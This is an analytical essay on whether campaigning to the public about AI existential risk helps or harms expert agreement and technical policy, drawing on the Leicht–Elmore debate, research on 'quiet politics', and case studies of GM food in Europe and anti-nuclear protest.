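# Does taking AI risk to the general public help or harm expert agreement and technical policy?

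## The argument against taking AI risk to the public, and the replies to it

In this dispute, AI risk means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. The worst case, existential risk, is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about whom to tell. Insider work means privately advising and lobbying officials, ministers' advisers, lawmakers or the AI companies themselves. Public outreach means raising the same worry with the general public through books, media, advertising, protest or petitions. Many who favour insider work think public outreach is harmful because it makes progress harder for everyone else working on the problem.

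For a long time, few people argued against caution about public outreach. Freitas-Groff (2017) reported in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that most people in the field thought only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. Nobody knew yet what to ask governments for, and regulation might restrict careful developers while careless ones carried on. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had also warned about publicity in 2016.

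Insider work then grew. Transformer's November 2025 overview, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, credits it with results in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, in the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test models, and in the testing and transparency duties of the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and by the time of the overview the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Supporters of insider work can cite these results, but sceptics can reply that little protected them once the politics changed.

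### The three premises

The argument against public outreach rests on a view of how good rules come about. It runs like this:

1. Officials, advised by experts, make technical policy.
2. Officials class a simplified public message with earlier campaigns that they think mistaken.
3. Open conflict creates camps, after which people discount expert opinion, or the experts themselves split.

So public outreach lowers the chance of good policy.

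One argument against taking AI risk to the public is that officials can make technical policy without public pressure. Technical policy means rules whose content depends on specialist knowledge, such as testing duties, reporting thresholds or standards. Few voters have a view on how much computing power a company may use before it must file a report, and a campaign is unlikely to give them one. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites as precedents the bureaucrats who manage risks from biological weapons and asteroids although hardly anybody asks them to, and US export controls, which seem to owe nothing to voter opinion. Lobbying an official is also quicker than changing public opinion, which matters to anyone who thinks dangerous systems are close.

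The second premise is about guilt by association, which means dismissing a claim because it resembles, or comes alongside, a campaign already thought mistaken. A message for millions has to be short, and a short message about a frightening new technology sounds like those of earlier campaigns, especially the ones against genetically modified (GM) food and nuclear power. Many technically minded people think those campaigns did real damage. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress*, for instance, blames activists for a decades-long delay to Golden Rice, a GM crop meant to prevent blindness and death in children. An official who shares that opinion can easily put people protesting about AI outside the ministry in the same group as those activists.

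The LessWrong post also argues that if the public divides into a "pro-safety" and an "anti-safety" side, cooperation with the second side gets harder, and any legitimate concern that doesn't suit the first side's ideology gets dropped. Climate change is the usual example of such polarization, the sorting of opinion along party or group lines. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, another LessWrong post, recalls that much of the public grew more sceptical of human-caused warming while the evidence and the experts were converging. The post also reports, from personal experience, that laypeople were easy to convince that AI might be an existential risk and machine learning researchers were very hard to convince. A friend of the writer who had worked at the AI company DeepMind thought the people raising the alarm seemed like a cult. This is only one person's reaction, but it shows how a specialist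 might be put off a claim by the people making it.

The conclusion covers two separate outcomes, expert consensus and policy quality. Expert consensus is the degree to which qualified researchers agree on a claim, as measured by surveys, reviews or joint statements. Policy quality depends on whether the rules reduce the danger enough to justify their burdens. A campaign could produce a clumsy law while leaving researchers' opinions unchanged, or it could annoy half the profession and still persuade legislators to pass a sound law. The worry about guilt by association mostly concerns policy, because it is about how officials respond to a message, and only the worry about camps directly concerns consensus.

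The reasoning also has a gap, because we can't infer whose interests technical rules will serve from the fact that officials and experts write them. Political scientists have studied that question for years.

### Quiet politics

Salience is the weight that voters and politicians give an issue compared with other issues. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, used it to explain who wins fights over corporate law. He compared the rules on corporate control, especially hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers of large firms got the rules they wanted in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. The outcome depended on whether voters were paying attention, not on which party governed. Culpepper (2010) wrote in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes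 up".

He calls the low-salience condition "quiet politics". Managers win there because they can lobby, legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, and they sit on the committees that draft the rules. A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), retells the case of the Peters Committee, which wrote a voluntary code of corporate governance for the Netherlands in 1997. A former chief executive chaired the committee, and its members represented share-issuing companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, but not unions. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance cite the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but it worked well for managers because it protected their takeover defences.

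The same tools stop working when salience is high. The collapse of the energy company Enron turned accounting firms' conflicts of interest into a public scandal. Elected politicians and parties then took an interest, and business journalists found it worth learning the technical details.

This research gives the first premise good support, but it also weakens the argument that relies on it. AI was a low-salience issue in the middle of 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When an issue has low salience, they write, elites and institutions decide policy. But the organised interests with the most influence in that process are usually companies. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power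 of business*, give Culpepper's reason, which is that governments need business expertise to understand complex, technical situations. Few subjects seem to fit that description better than the most advanced AI models, which a handful of firms build and understand best.

The insiders' bet is still defensible. Expertise and access bring influence in quiet politics, and companies aren't the only ones that have them. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites research on Denmark, where powerful trade unions also benefit from deals made out of public view. Researchers who worry about AI have expertise and, in some capitals, access. Whether they have enough to compete with the companies is an empirical question.

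US agencies must invite written comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and extracted every source the commenters cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. So in these comments, companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical material. The study also gives some support to people who prefer to work through official channels. It leaves out mass-comment campaigns, in which many people submit nearly the same text, because earlier research found that they have little measurable influence on final rules. It also cites a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency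 officials said they valued data and technical recommendations. But it cites other work showing that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on agencies' final decisions, and public comments don't record what is said in private meetings.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie who writes about AI politics, made the fullest recent version of the argument against public outreach in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. A popular book on extinction from AI was due out two weeks later, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, was gaining supporters. Leicht objected to deliberately building a mass movement backed by funders and organisers. He thinks the field has two assets, existing public support for regulation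 and its credibility as a source of expertise, and that such a movement would damage both.

Leicht first argues that a mass movement would struggle to update its demands. Nobody knows yet which policies would make AI safe, and the useful ones change with the technology. If campaigners had settled in earlier years on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or on special rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, they would have been stuck by 2025 with a demand that no longer worked. A small group of specialists can drop a demand quickly, but in a mass movement a change of goal feels like betrayal and leads to infighting. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because they could measure their progress by road deaths. The risk of extinction has no comparable measure. Leicht's other comparison, the campaign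 for Britain to leave the European Union, is weaker. He says that it united people around a single demand and could not transfer them to another, but much of that coalition later regrouped around migration under the same leader. This suggests that movements can change their demands, though his doubt that they can do so in step with the technical evidence seems sound.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. He thinks the arguments about losing control of AI are too intricate to draw large protests, so organisers would have to appeal to fear for jobs, environmental worries and dislike of technology companies, and those causes would end up setting the movement's direction. Message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues support his view of what mobilises people. Among 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and to children had the most power to mobilise, and existential risk came last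 in every demographic group. The researchers take this as a reason to campaign on jobs and children, since any rise in salience should create demand for regulation. Leicht would answer that a politician can satisfy a general demand for "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about the gravest dangers.

The most original part of the essay is the charge of astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. Leicht argues that when 5,000 people turn up, politicians care mainly about what this reveals about the wider public mood. If it comes out that wealthy donors incubated the group, politicians discount the turnout as evidence and also become suspicious of people who would have complained anyway. Leicht thinks opposition that looked genuine helped persuade 99 senators to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, and that visible movement-building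 beforehand would have given the ban's supporters a rebuttal. He adds that senior Trump administration officials were already tracing where safety groups get their money and dismissing much of what they could link to the major funders.

Leicht's last argument is that a public campaign would harm experts. Most people know little about the case for AI safety, so the most visible protesters would define it for them, and opponents would blame researchers and policy groups for every excess. Leicht accepts that confrontational activists sometimes help moderates, which is known as the radical flank effect, but only when onlookers can tell the two apart, and shared funders would make that difficult. He prefers narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency on one subject, such as artists' groups on copyright, unions on work, or the youth group Encode, which made progress on legislation against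 child sexual abuse material.

Leicht's 2026 follow-up, *Seductive Salience*, extended the claim from movements to public attention in general. Leicht argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, its fate depends more on inflation, unemployment and the general mood than on anything AI is doing. Public pressure works well for stopping a bill that many groups oppose for different reasons, but poorly for working out what a bill should say. Some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, cannot happen without public pressure. Others, including in his view safety rules for the most advanced models, must be so precise that getting them slightly wrong does more harm than good.

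That is the best argument for keeping technical policy out of public view, but it may have come too late. In August 2026, the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* remarked that AI had become much more salient in six months. Leicht expected members of the next Congress to conclude that they could not face another election having done nothing about AI.

### The replies

Holly Elmore, who became executive director of PauseAI US, made the opposite case in a 2023 essay, two years before Leicht's. She borrows a distinction from animal welfare campaigning between an inside game, which means working within the institutions one wants to change, and an outside game, which means putting pressure on them from outside. She places tactics on a spectrum between the two and observes that people worried about AI had concentrated at the inside end. She argues that this made sense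 while the subject sounded like science fiction and only people with access could raise it, but no longer did after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

Elmore claims that each end of the spectrum makes the other stronger. In animal welfare, when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up growing meat from cells, the Good Food Institute could welcome the investment while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Companies make concessions to polite reformers more readily when the alternative is dealing with less polite critics. An outside evaluator who wants to test a company's AI model has to ask politely, and the company can refuse. With enough public pressure, Elmore suggests, companies might ask for the evaluation themselves.

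She also answers the complaint about changing policy requests, saying that campaigners supply a law's general aim and specialists work out its wording. A demand to "pause AI" is hard to misread, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. This division of labor works if specialists are still involved when drafting starts and if voters accept the draft as what they asked for. Leicht doubts that voters would.

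Elmore concedes that polarization is the biggest danger of her approach, and imagines Donald Trump adopting the pause as a slogan and making it useless overnight. But she thinks AI will become a party issue whatever campaigners do, and her remedy is a coalition too broad to be assigned to one side. She and Leicht differ most sharply here, because he thinks a broad coalition leads to capture. Taking in more kinds of people makes a movement harder to pin to a party but also harder to keep on the subject of catastrophic risk, and no one has yet shown how to avoid both polarization and capture.

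The second reply is that if quiet politics favours the side with the most lobbyists, it is where advocates of caution are weakest. Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists, one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future, a network backed by investors and AI executives, also started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

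These figures do not measure spending to oppose safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, and a company's lobbyists can argue for one rule and against another. Leicht says the safety side has money, good policy ideas and friends in government, so this is not like a contest between poor charities and big tobacco. He warns companies that refusing every compromise will only bring populist anger and worse laws later. But companies will fear that outcome only if the anger is real and somebody can direct it. His bargain therefore depends on outside pressure that he tells his own side not to build, and it is consistent only because he expects the pressure to arrive anyway.

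Insiders also have their own reputation to worry about. Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in a survey of 17 prominent figures in the field that outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which recounts the survey, argues that years of closed-door work left a vacuum that lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in the same article that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that show up will shape what it passes.

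The democratic reply does not depend on whether outreach works. It holds that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether others may impose it on them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay from 2026, calls this "the oldest demand in democratic politics". Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, writing in The Conversation in 2023, reported that 64.6% of US adults in their 2020 survey wanted the public to have a say in how society applies science and technology, while 27.8% agreed that scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public. The researchers also argue that public input improves decisions. Scientists took almost no public input when they met at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s to settle the future of gene-splicing research. The Wisconsin group thinks wider participation would probably have put cost and access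 on the agenda, and that today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease might have been affordable as a result. That example is speculative. A stronger reason to consult the public is that specialists can estimate how likely an accident is, but their training does not teach them how much danger other people ought to accept.

Leicht says this objection keeps him up at night. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to some quiet in which to attempt a solution, at least until the next presidential election, after which voters can judge their record. That is a fair account of how representative government handles most subjects, such as tax, where voters can punish a bad law at the next election. It is weaker for existential risk, because an existential catastrophe may be impossible to put right.

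### What would count as evidence

A demanding rule supports the claim that officials and experts make technical policy if it passed while few voters cared, bound companies against their wishes and outlasted the government that wrote it. The hopeful version of the claim adds that policy made with little public attention is also good policy. Rules that soften as soon as industry objects are evidence against that version. The revocation of Biden's executive order is too, but only moderate evidence, because a new president can cancel any predecessor's order, popular or not.

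Guilt by association is a claim about how officials react, so opinion polls of the public cannot test it. The useful evidence is what ministers, civil servants and lawmakers did after a campaign: whether they stopped taking meetings, cited GM food or nuclear power as a reason for doubt, or took up the subject because constituents had written to them. The argument also tends to blur whether officials dismissed the campaigns against GM food and nuclear power or gave in to them against scientific advice. Either would be a reason for caution, but the first suggests that a campaign on AI would be ignored, and the second that it would succeed and produce a bad rule.

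The claim about camps has to be checked against timing. If the gap between parties in polls widened only after party leaders took sides, it is not good evidence against the campaigners, since voters infer what their side thinks from its leaders. Expert consensus has to be measured separately, ideally through repeated surveys of the same kinds of researchers before and after a burst of publicity, or through joint statements signed by people from both sides of an earlier quarrel. A fall in agreement after a campaign would support the premise, more so if researchers named the campaign as their reason. There is at least one anecdote on the other side. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* records that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its users in early 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about such systems, said he had become more concerned about their dangers.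 However, he was reacting to the product and to the haste of the companies behind it, not to a campaign.

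## Genetically modified food in Europe, from 1996 to today

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species so that the plant resists insects or survives weedkiller. Shipments of GM crops began reaching Europe in 1996. Within about five years, campaigners had got GM ingredients out of the big supermarkets. European governments had also given in to the campaign and stopped approving new GM products, although most scientists thought the approved ones were safe.

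### From obscurity to a halt in approvals

Few Europeans had a view on GM food before 1996. Researchers first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973. Environmental groups and Green parties began asking for controls in the 1980s, when most people had not heard of the technology. Hardly any voters noticed when the European Community passed its first law on the release of GM organisms in 1990.

In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably infected people, after long describing it as no threat to them. American GM crops began arriving in Europe the same year. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how newspapers went within a day from celebrating a world first to using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within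 three days were writing about eugenics and designer babies. BSE and Dolly had no bearing on whether GM food was safe to eat, but BSE had made people nervous about their food, and GM imports arrived while Europe was still arguing about how to regulate them. In the United States the rules were already in place and farmers had planted millions of acres.

Gaskell's research group tracked the change through Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. About half of the respondents gave one of three common sets of answers, and the researchers call this half the "decided public". Supporters approved and saw no risk, risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk but approved anyway, and opponents saw a risk and no benefit. The table shows the percentage of the decided public who were opponents, calculated from the levels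 of support in Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues' *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (2006).

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | 55 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | 60 | 46 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
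| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |

Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose in all fifteen countries then in the EU, by ten points or more in nine of them. These figures don't cover whole populations, but people often quote them as if they did, which makes the swing look bigger than it was. Among everyone interviewed across the EU, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32% to 21%. The others gave mixed or incomplete answers.

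It is also hard to say how much of the change campaigners caused. Britain's score on an index of optimism about biotechnology, which subtracts pessimists from optimists, fell from 53 in 1991 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, so more than half of the fall came before the campaign reached its height. The best hint that campaigning had an effect of its own comes from Greece, where opposition rose more than anywhere else. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts, may be the reason.

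In March 1998, the small British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients. The larger European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The chains acted mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they had found anything unsafe. But people in British focus groups told Gaskell's team that the withdrawals confirmed their suspicion that they had been eating unsafe food for years without anyone telling them.

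From 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals, and the EU issued none for the next few years. Britain had a voluntary halt to commercial planting, which the government had agreed with the industry, according to the environmental news service edie. The EU then wrote stricter rules on approving and labelling GM products, starting with a directive in 2001. In 2006 Gaskell and colleagues concluded that the new rules seemed to have done little to calm the public. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million.

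### Why a small campaign won

The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, and others took their clothes off at the World Food Summit. There seems to have been no march of tens of thousands against GM food in the late 1990s. A few groups destroyed experimental crops, often in secret, because they cared more about making field trials expensive than about publicity. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

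The companies had far more money than their opponents. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, while opinion was turning against its products. The industry's advantages helped it much less once voters were paying attention, as one would expect from Culpepper's work on quiet politics.

GM food was also easy to campaign against. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods, because shoppers could see no benefit in them. Europeans in the same survey accepted GM medicines, which they thought risky but worth having. Supermarkets could therefore drop GM ingredients without depriving customers of anything they wanted. Activists did not need the public to share their main complaint. Many of them campaigned about damage to the environment, but Europeans were neutral about GM crops and hostile only to GM food. They worried about its safety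 and about the lack of labels that would have let them avoid it.

Protesters also had allies in government. Green parties sat in several national governments, and some Christian Democrats were sympathetic. Consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups joined the environmentalists. This coalition was too mixed for GM food to become one party's issue, and it won without the left-right split that people fear for AI.

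The last factor was how the EU made decisions. A company applied to one member state, and if others objected, all the governments voted. The five that made the 1999 declaration together had enough votes to block approval. In four of them, opposition among the decided public was well above the European average of 53%, and in Italy it was just below. But the halt also applied in the Netherlands and Spain, where at least 70% of the decided public supported GM food. Campaigners therefore had to win in only a few countries, because the strictest governments could then hold up approvals across the EU. Companies facing different bans in different countries also had reason to accept a strict common rule.

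### What the scientists thought

Scientists did not come to share the public's doubts about GM food. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM foods generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) describes a scientific consensus that GM and gene-edited crops pose no new risks compared with conventionally bred ones. Its publisher campaigns for lighter regulation, but most scientists agree with it about the risks.

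An 88% majority nearly two decades later would be surprising if the campaign had split the experts, so the figure counts against the idea that a loud public quarrel must break up agreement among researchers. But it comes from the United States, where the campaign was weaker, and from an association whose members work in every branch of science. There is also no matching survey from before 1996 to compare it with.

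Scientists' standing with the public did suffer, at least for a while. Gaskell reported in 2000 that people who saw a scientist on television wondered whether they were looking at an independent researcher or a businessman with an interest in the product. They had similar doubts about governments that both promoted and regulated biotechnology. The damage does not seem to have lasted. Gaskell and colleagues found that trust in university and industry scientists rose substantially between 1999 and 2005, when about six in ten Europeans wanted experts to decide questions about new technology on the scientific evidence. Yet people who again trusted experts in general ignored them on GM food, which 58% of people who had formed an opinion still opposed.

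### GM Nation?

In May 2002 the British government announced a national debate, to be held before any decision on growing the GM crops then in farm trials. The Royal Society's *GM Science Review* (2003) lists its three parts: a public debate, a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, record that ministers promised to weigh the views of lay people as well as those of their expert advisers.

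The public part, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in the summer of 2003. McCarthy reported in the press that it included 675 public meetings and drew more than 36,000 written responses. Just over half of the active participants opposed growing GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, and almost all the others wanted at least one new condition met first. The steering board also reported, according to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), that the more people engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes became. If that is right, it is evidence against the view that better information would have won public acceptance for GM food.

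But most people who fill in a form about GM crops already care about the subject. The evaluators therefore commissioned the polling company MORI to put equivalent questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people straight after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the two sets of answers and concluded that the volunteers had not been fully representative. It found a good deal of ambivalence in the wider public as well as outright opposition.

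MORI's other polls cast doubt on the claim that attitudes hardened, at least outside the debate's meetings. In response to the same question, 56% of people were opposed in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% after the debate. The shift was almost entirely to "neither" or "don't know" rather than to support.

In the representative sample, 85% thought that not enough was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, and only 19% were confident that the government was regulating it adequately. But 45% also thought GM crops could benefit consumers, and 56% thought they could benefit people in developing countries. A minister could reasonably have cited either the representative sample or the volunteers to justify waiting for more research, but only the volunteers' answers supported a permanent ban.

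The evaluators blamed the organisers for some of the trouble. One of them told FoodNavigator, in *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), that a public debate needs careful design, time and probably a little more money. As Leicht points out, politicians read a protest for what it reveals about the wider public mood. Because the two samples differed, anyone who read GM Nation? that way would have misjudged the public mood, even though the turnout was genuine.

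An earlier dispute over biotechnology went better. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to leave the safety of gene-splicing experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the scientists. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the city set up a review board that held public meetings twice a week throughout the autumn. Scientists explained their plans, residents questioned them, and everyone knew that the council might ban the work if the board could not agree on rules. The ordinance of February 1977 added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to the federal guidelines, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

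Cambridge residents were at least as worried as the British volunteers, but they had months instead of weeks, were dealing with a few nearby laboratories, and had to write a rule that researchers could accept. Participants in GM Nation? gave their opinions and left the rule to others. One city is weak evidence, but it does show that public alarm and careful technical policy can go together when the public helps draft the policy.

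### The long road to the 2026 law

GM food also best shows how long a rule can outlast the conditions that produced it. The EU's 2001 law covers organisms according to the technique used to make them. In 2012 researchers described CRISPR, a tool that can make a small, precise change in a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from elsewhere. Conventional breeding could have produced some of the same changes. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the new techniques still fell under the 2001 law.

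Reform took another eight years. According to the European Commission, national governments asked for a study in 2019, the Commission delivered it in 2021, and a proposal followed in July 2023. Parliament and governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the new regulation by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for verifying which plants qualify.

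The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two classes. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of genetic changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could produce. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants like any others. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GM rules, with risk assessment, authorisation and labels. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that member states may still ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants that the EU has authorised. At Parliament's request, a plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide can't qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Organic farmers may not use either class.

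Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, count these exclusions among the reform's remaining limitations and note that the EU still has no equivalent route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. The reform does not ease the rules for the crops that started the dispute, those with genes from unrelated species. The halt that five governments began in 1999 will have led, by 2028, to a partial loosening of the rules for a different technology, gene editing.

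I think the campaign is less to blame for this rigidity than critics usually suppose. The original law of 1990 already regulated by technique, and officials and experts wrote it when the public was paying almost no attention, so rules made without public pressure can be badly aimed too. The campaign made that rule much stricter and then too politically risky to change. Among Britons who had decided, opposition fell from 53% in 1999 to 37% in 2002 before rising again, and the law did not change with it.

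### Did later warnings become "another GM"?

British officials who had lived through the GM quarrel appear to have become less inclined to dismiss public fears about new technology, whereas the guilt-by-association argument implies they should have become more so. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter from the evaluators' book on GM Nation?, describes government circles as preoccupied with regaining public trust after BSE and other failures. IIED, a research institute in London, finds the same change in the rules for scientific advice. The government's chief scientific adviser, Robert May, issued guidelines in 1997, and a proposed code for advisory committees in 2000 stressed openness and an "inclusive" approach. From 2005 a programme called Sciencewise organised discussions between the public and policymakers on difficult scientific questions, and Involve's *What the public say* counts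 13 of them in its first years.

BSE probably did more than GM food to bring about this consultation, and officials who consult the public don't necessarily take its advice. They may hold a public dialogue to prevent another revolt. But officials who do so fear a public campaign, and are far from ignoring it.

The public did not turn against other new technologies either. In 2005, only 9% of people with an opinion on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, opposed it, even though it had seemed the most likely subject of the next scare. Gaskell and colleagues found no sign that hostility to GM food was part of a wider disenchantment with science. Many respondents had barely heard of nanotechnology, however, so the result is weak evidence of how they might have responded to a determined campaign against it.

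This evidence does not rule out one form of guilt by association. People who wanted the 2026 reform now treat GM food as a standard example of overregulation, and Breakthrough Journal describes "decades of precautionary red tape". An official who shares that view may see any public call for precaution as the start of the same mistake. This would be a reaction to the campaign's success, appearing years later among people who had to live with the rules.

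### How far the comparison fits AI

AI closely resembles GM food in some ways. It is a new technology controlled by a few rich companies, and governments promote it while regulating it, a combination that made Europeans suspicious of GM food. The European case shows that small groups can beat such companies without a disaster to point to, but they needed allies in government and events that caught the public's attention, even irrelevant ones like the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

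Other parts of the comparison with AI fit badly. The campaign against GM food opposed the judgement of most scientists, while many leading AI researchers share the worry about AI. An official who suspects that AI protesters are the new anti-GM activists can ask the people who build the systems, and a good number will say the danger is real. This makes it considerably harder to discredit the protesters by association. It offers less protection against crude rules, because experts can agree that a danger exists and still have no say in the rule a frightened legislature adopts.

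AI campaigners also lack some of the advantages that campaigners against GM food had in the 1990s. Many people find AI useful, and the European surveys suggest that people will accept risks from a technology they find useful. Supermarkets could drop GM food at little cost, but no similar business stands between AI developers and the public. The EU's AI Act sets common rules for the most powerful models, so a few worried governments can't stop them as five did with GM crops. Governments also see AI as a source of military power, whereas no country expected to be militarily weaker without GM crops.

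The biggest difference is whether a mistake can be corrected. If Europe was wrong about GM food, it can still recover some of the lost harvests and research by changing the law, even a quarter of a century late, but if governments wrongly allow a dangerous AI system, they may have no chance to correct the error. Someone who takes existential risk seriously could therefore reasonably prefer a clumsy rule that lasts to a clever one that industry gradually weakens. That preference makes sense only if the clumsy rule reduces the danger. The 2001 law was eleven years old when CRISPR appeared, and it handled the new technique badly for well over a decade. AI methods change much faster than plant breeding, so a rule that campaigners tied to one way of building a system could become useless against the next while remaining just as hard to repeal.

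## Nuclear power and the campaign against nuclear testing

Critics of public campaigns cite nuclear power almost as often as GM food. The movement against reactors emerged in the 1970s. It followed a mass campaign in the 1950s, in which scientists warned the public about fallout, the radioactive dust that weapons tests scattered around the world. Both campaigns relied on the same uncertain science about how small doses of radiation affect people. Many energy experts now regret the campaign against reactors, but hardly anyone wants governments to resume testing bombs in the open air.

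### How protest against reactors changed policy

*Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb's comparison of 18 industrial democracies, reports that all the political parties supported nuclear power in the 1960s. Opposition started among people who lived near planned plants. After oil prices jumped in 1973, several governments announced many more reactors, which brought the dispute to many more towns. In early 1975 a few hundred protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police cleared them out, but several thousand people came back a few days later, and the occupation lasted most of the year.

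In the United States, experts disagreed about nuclear safety before the mass protests began. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an American weapons laboratory, argued from 1969 that the official limits on radiation exposure were far too loose, and engineers inside the US reactor programme doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work. An earlier study that Kolb cites found strong conflict among scientists in every country it covered, including those where policy hardly changed.

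In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that similar movements got very different results in four countries because the countries differed in how easily critics could get a hearing and how reliably the government could carry out its plans. The last column of the table gives the average delay by 1984 for reactors that were due to open between 1976 and 1980.

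| Country | Access for critics | Government's ability to carry out plans | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 |
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 |

Access to political institutions affected how people protested. Swedes and Americans mostly lobbied, voted and testified at hearings, while the French and Germans more often occupied sites. But delays in building plants depended more on whether the government could push its plans through. Building an American plant required the cooperation of licensing boards, courts, state regulators and a private utility, and opponents could pressure all of them. In France, a state-owned utility built the reactors, and courts dismissed most of the lawsuits.

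Sweden's politicians took up the dispute, held a referendum in 1980 and set a date for closing the reactors, but later governments dropped that date. In the United States and West Germany, the dispute ended in stalemate, as governments couldn't finish their planned nuclear programmes but didn't adopt their opponents' energy policies either. This fits Leicht's view that public pressure is better at stopping things than at designing them.

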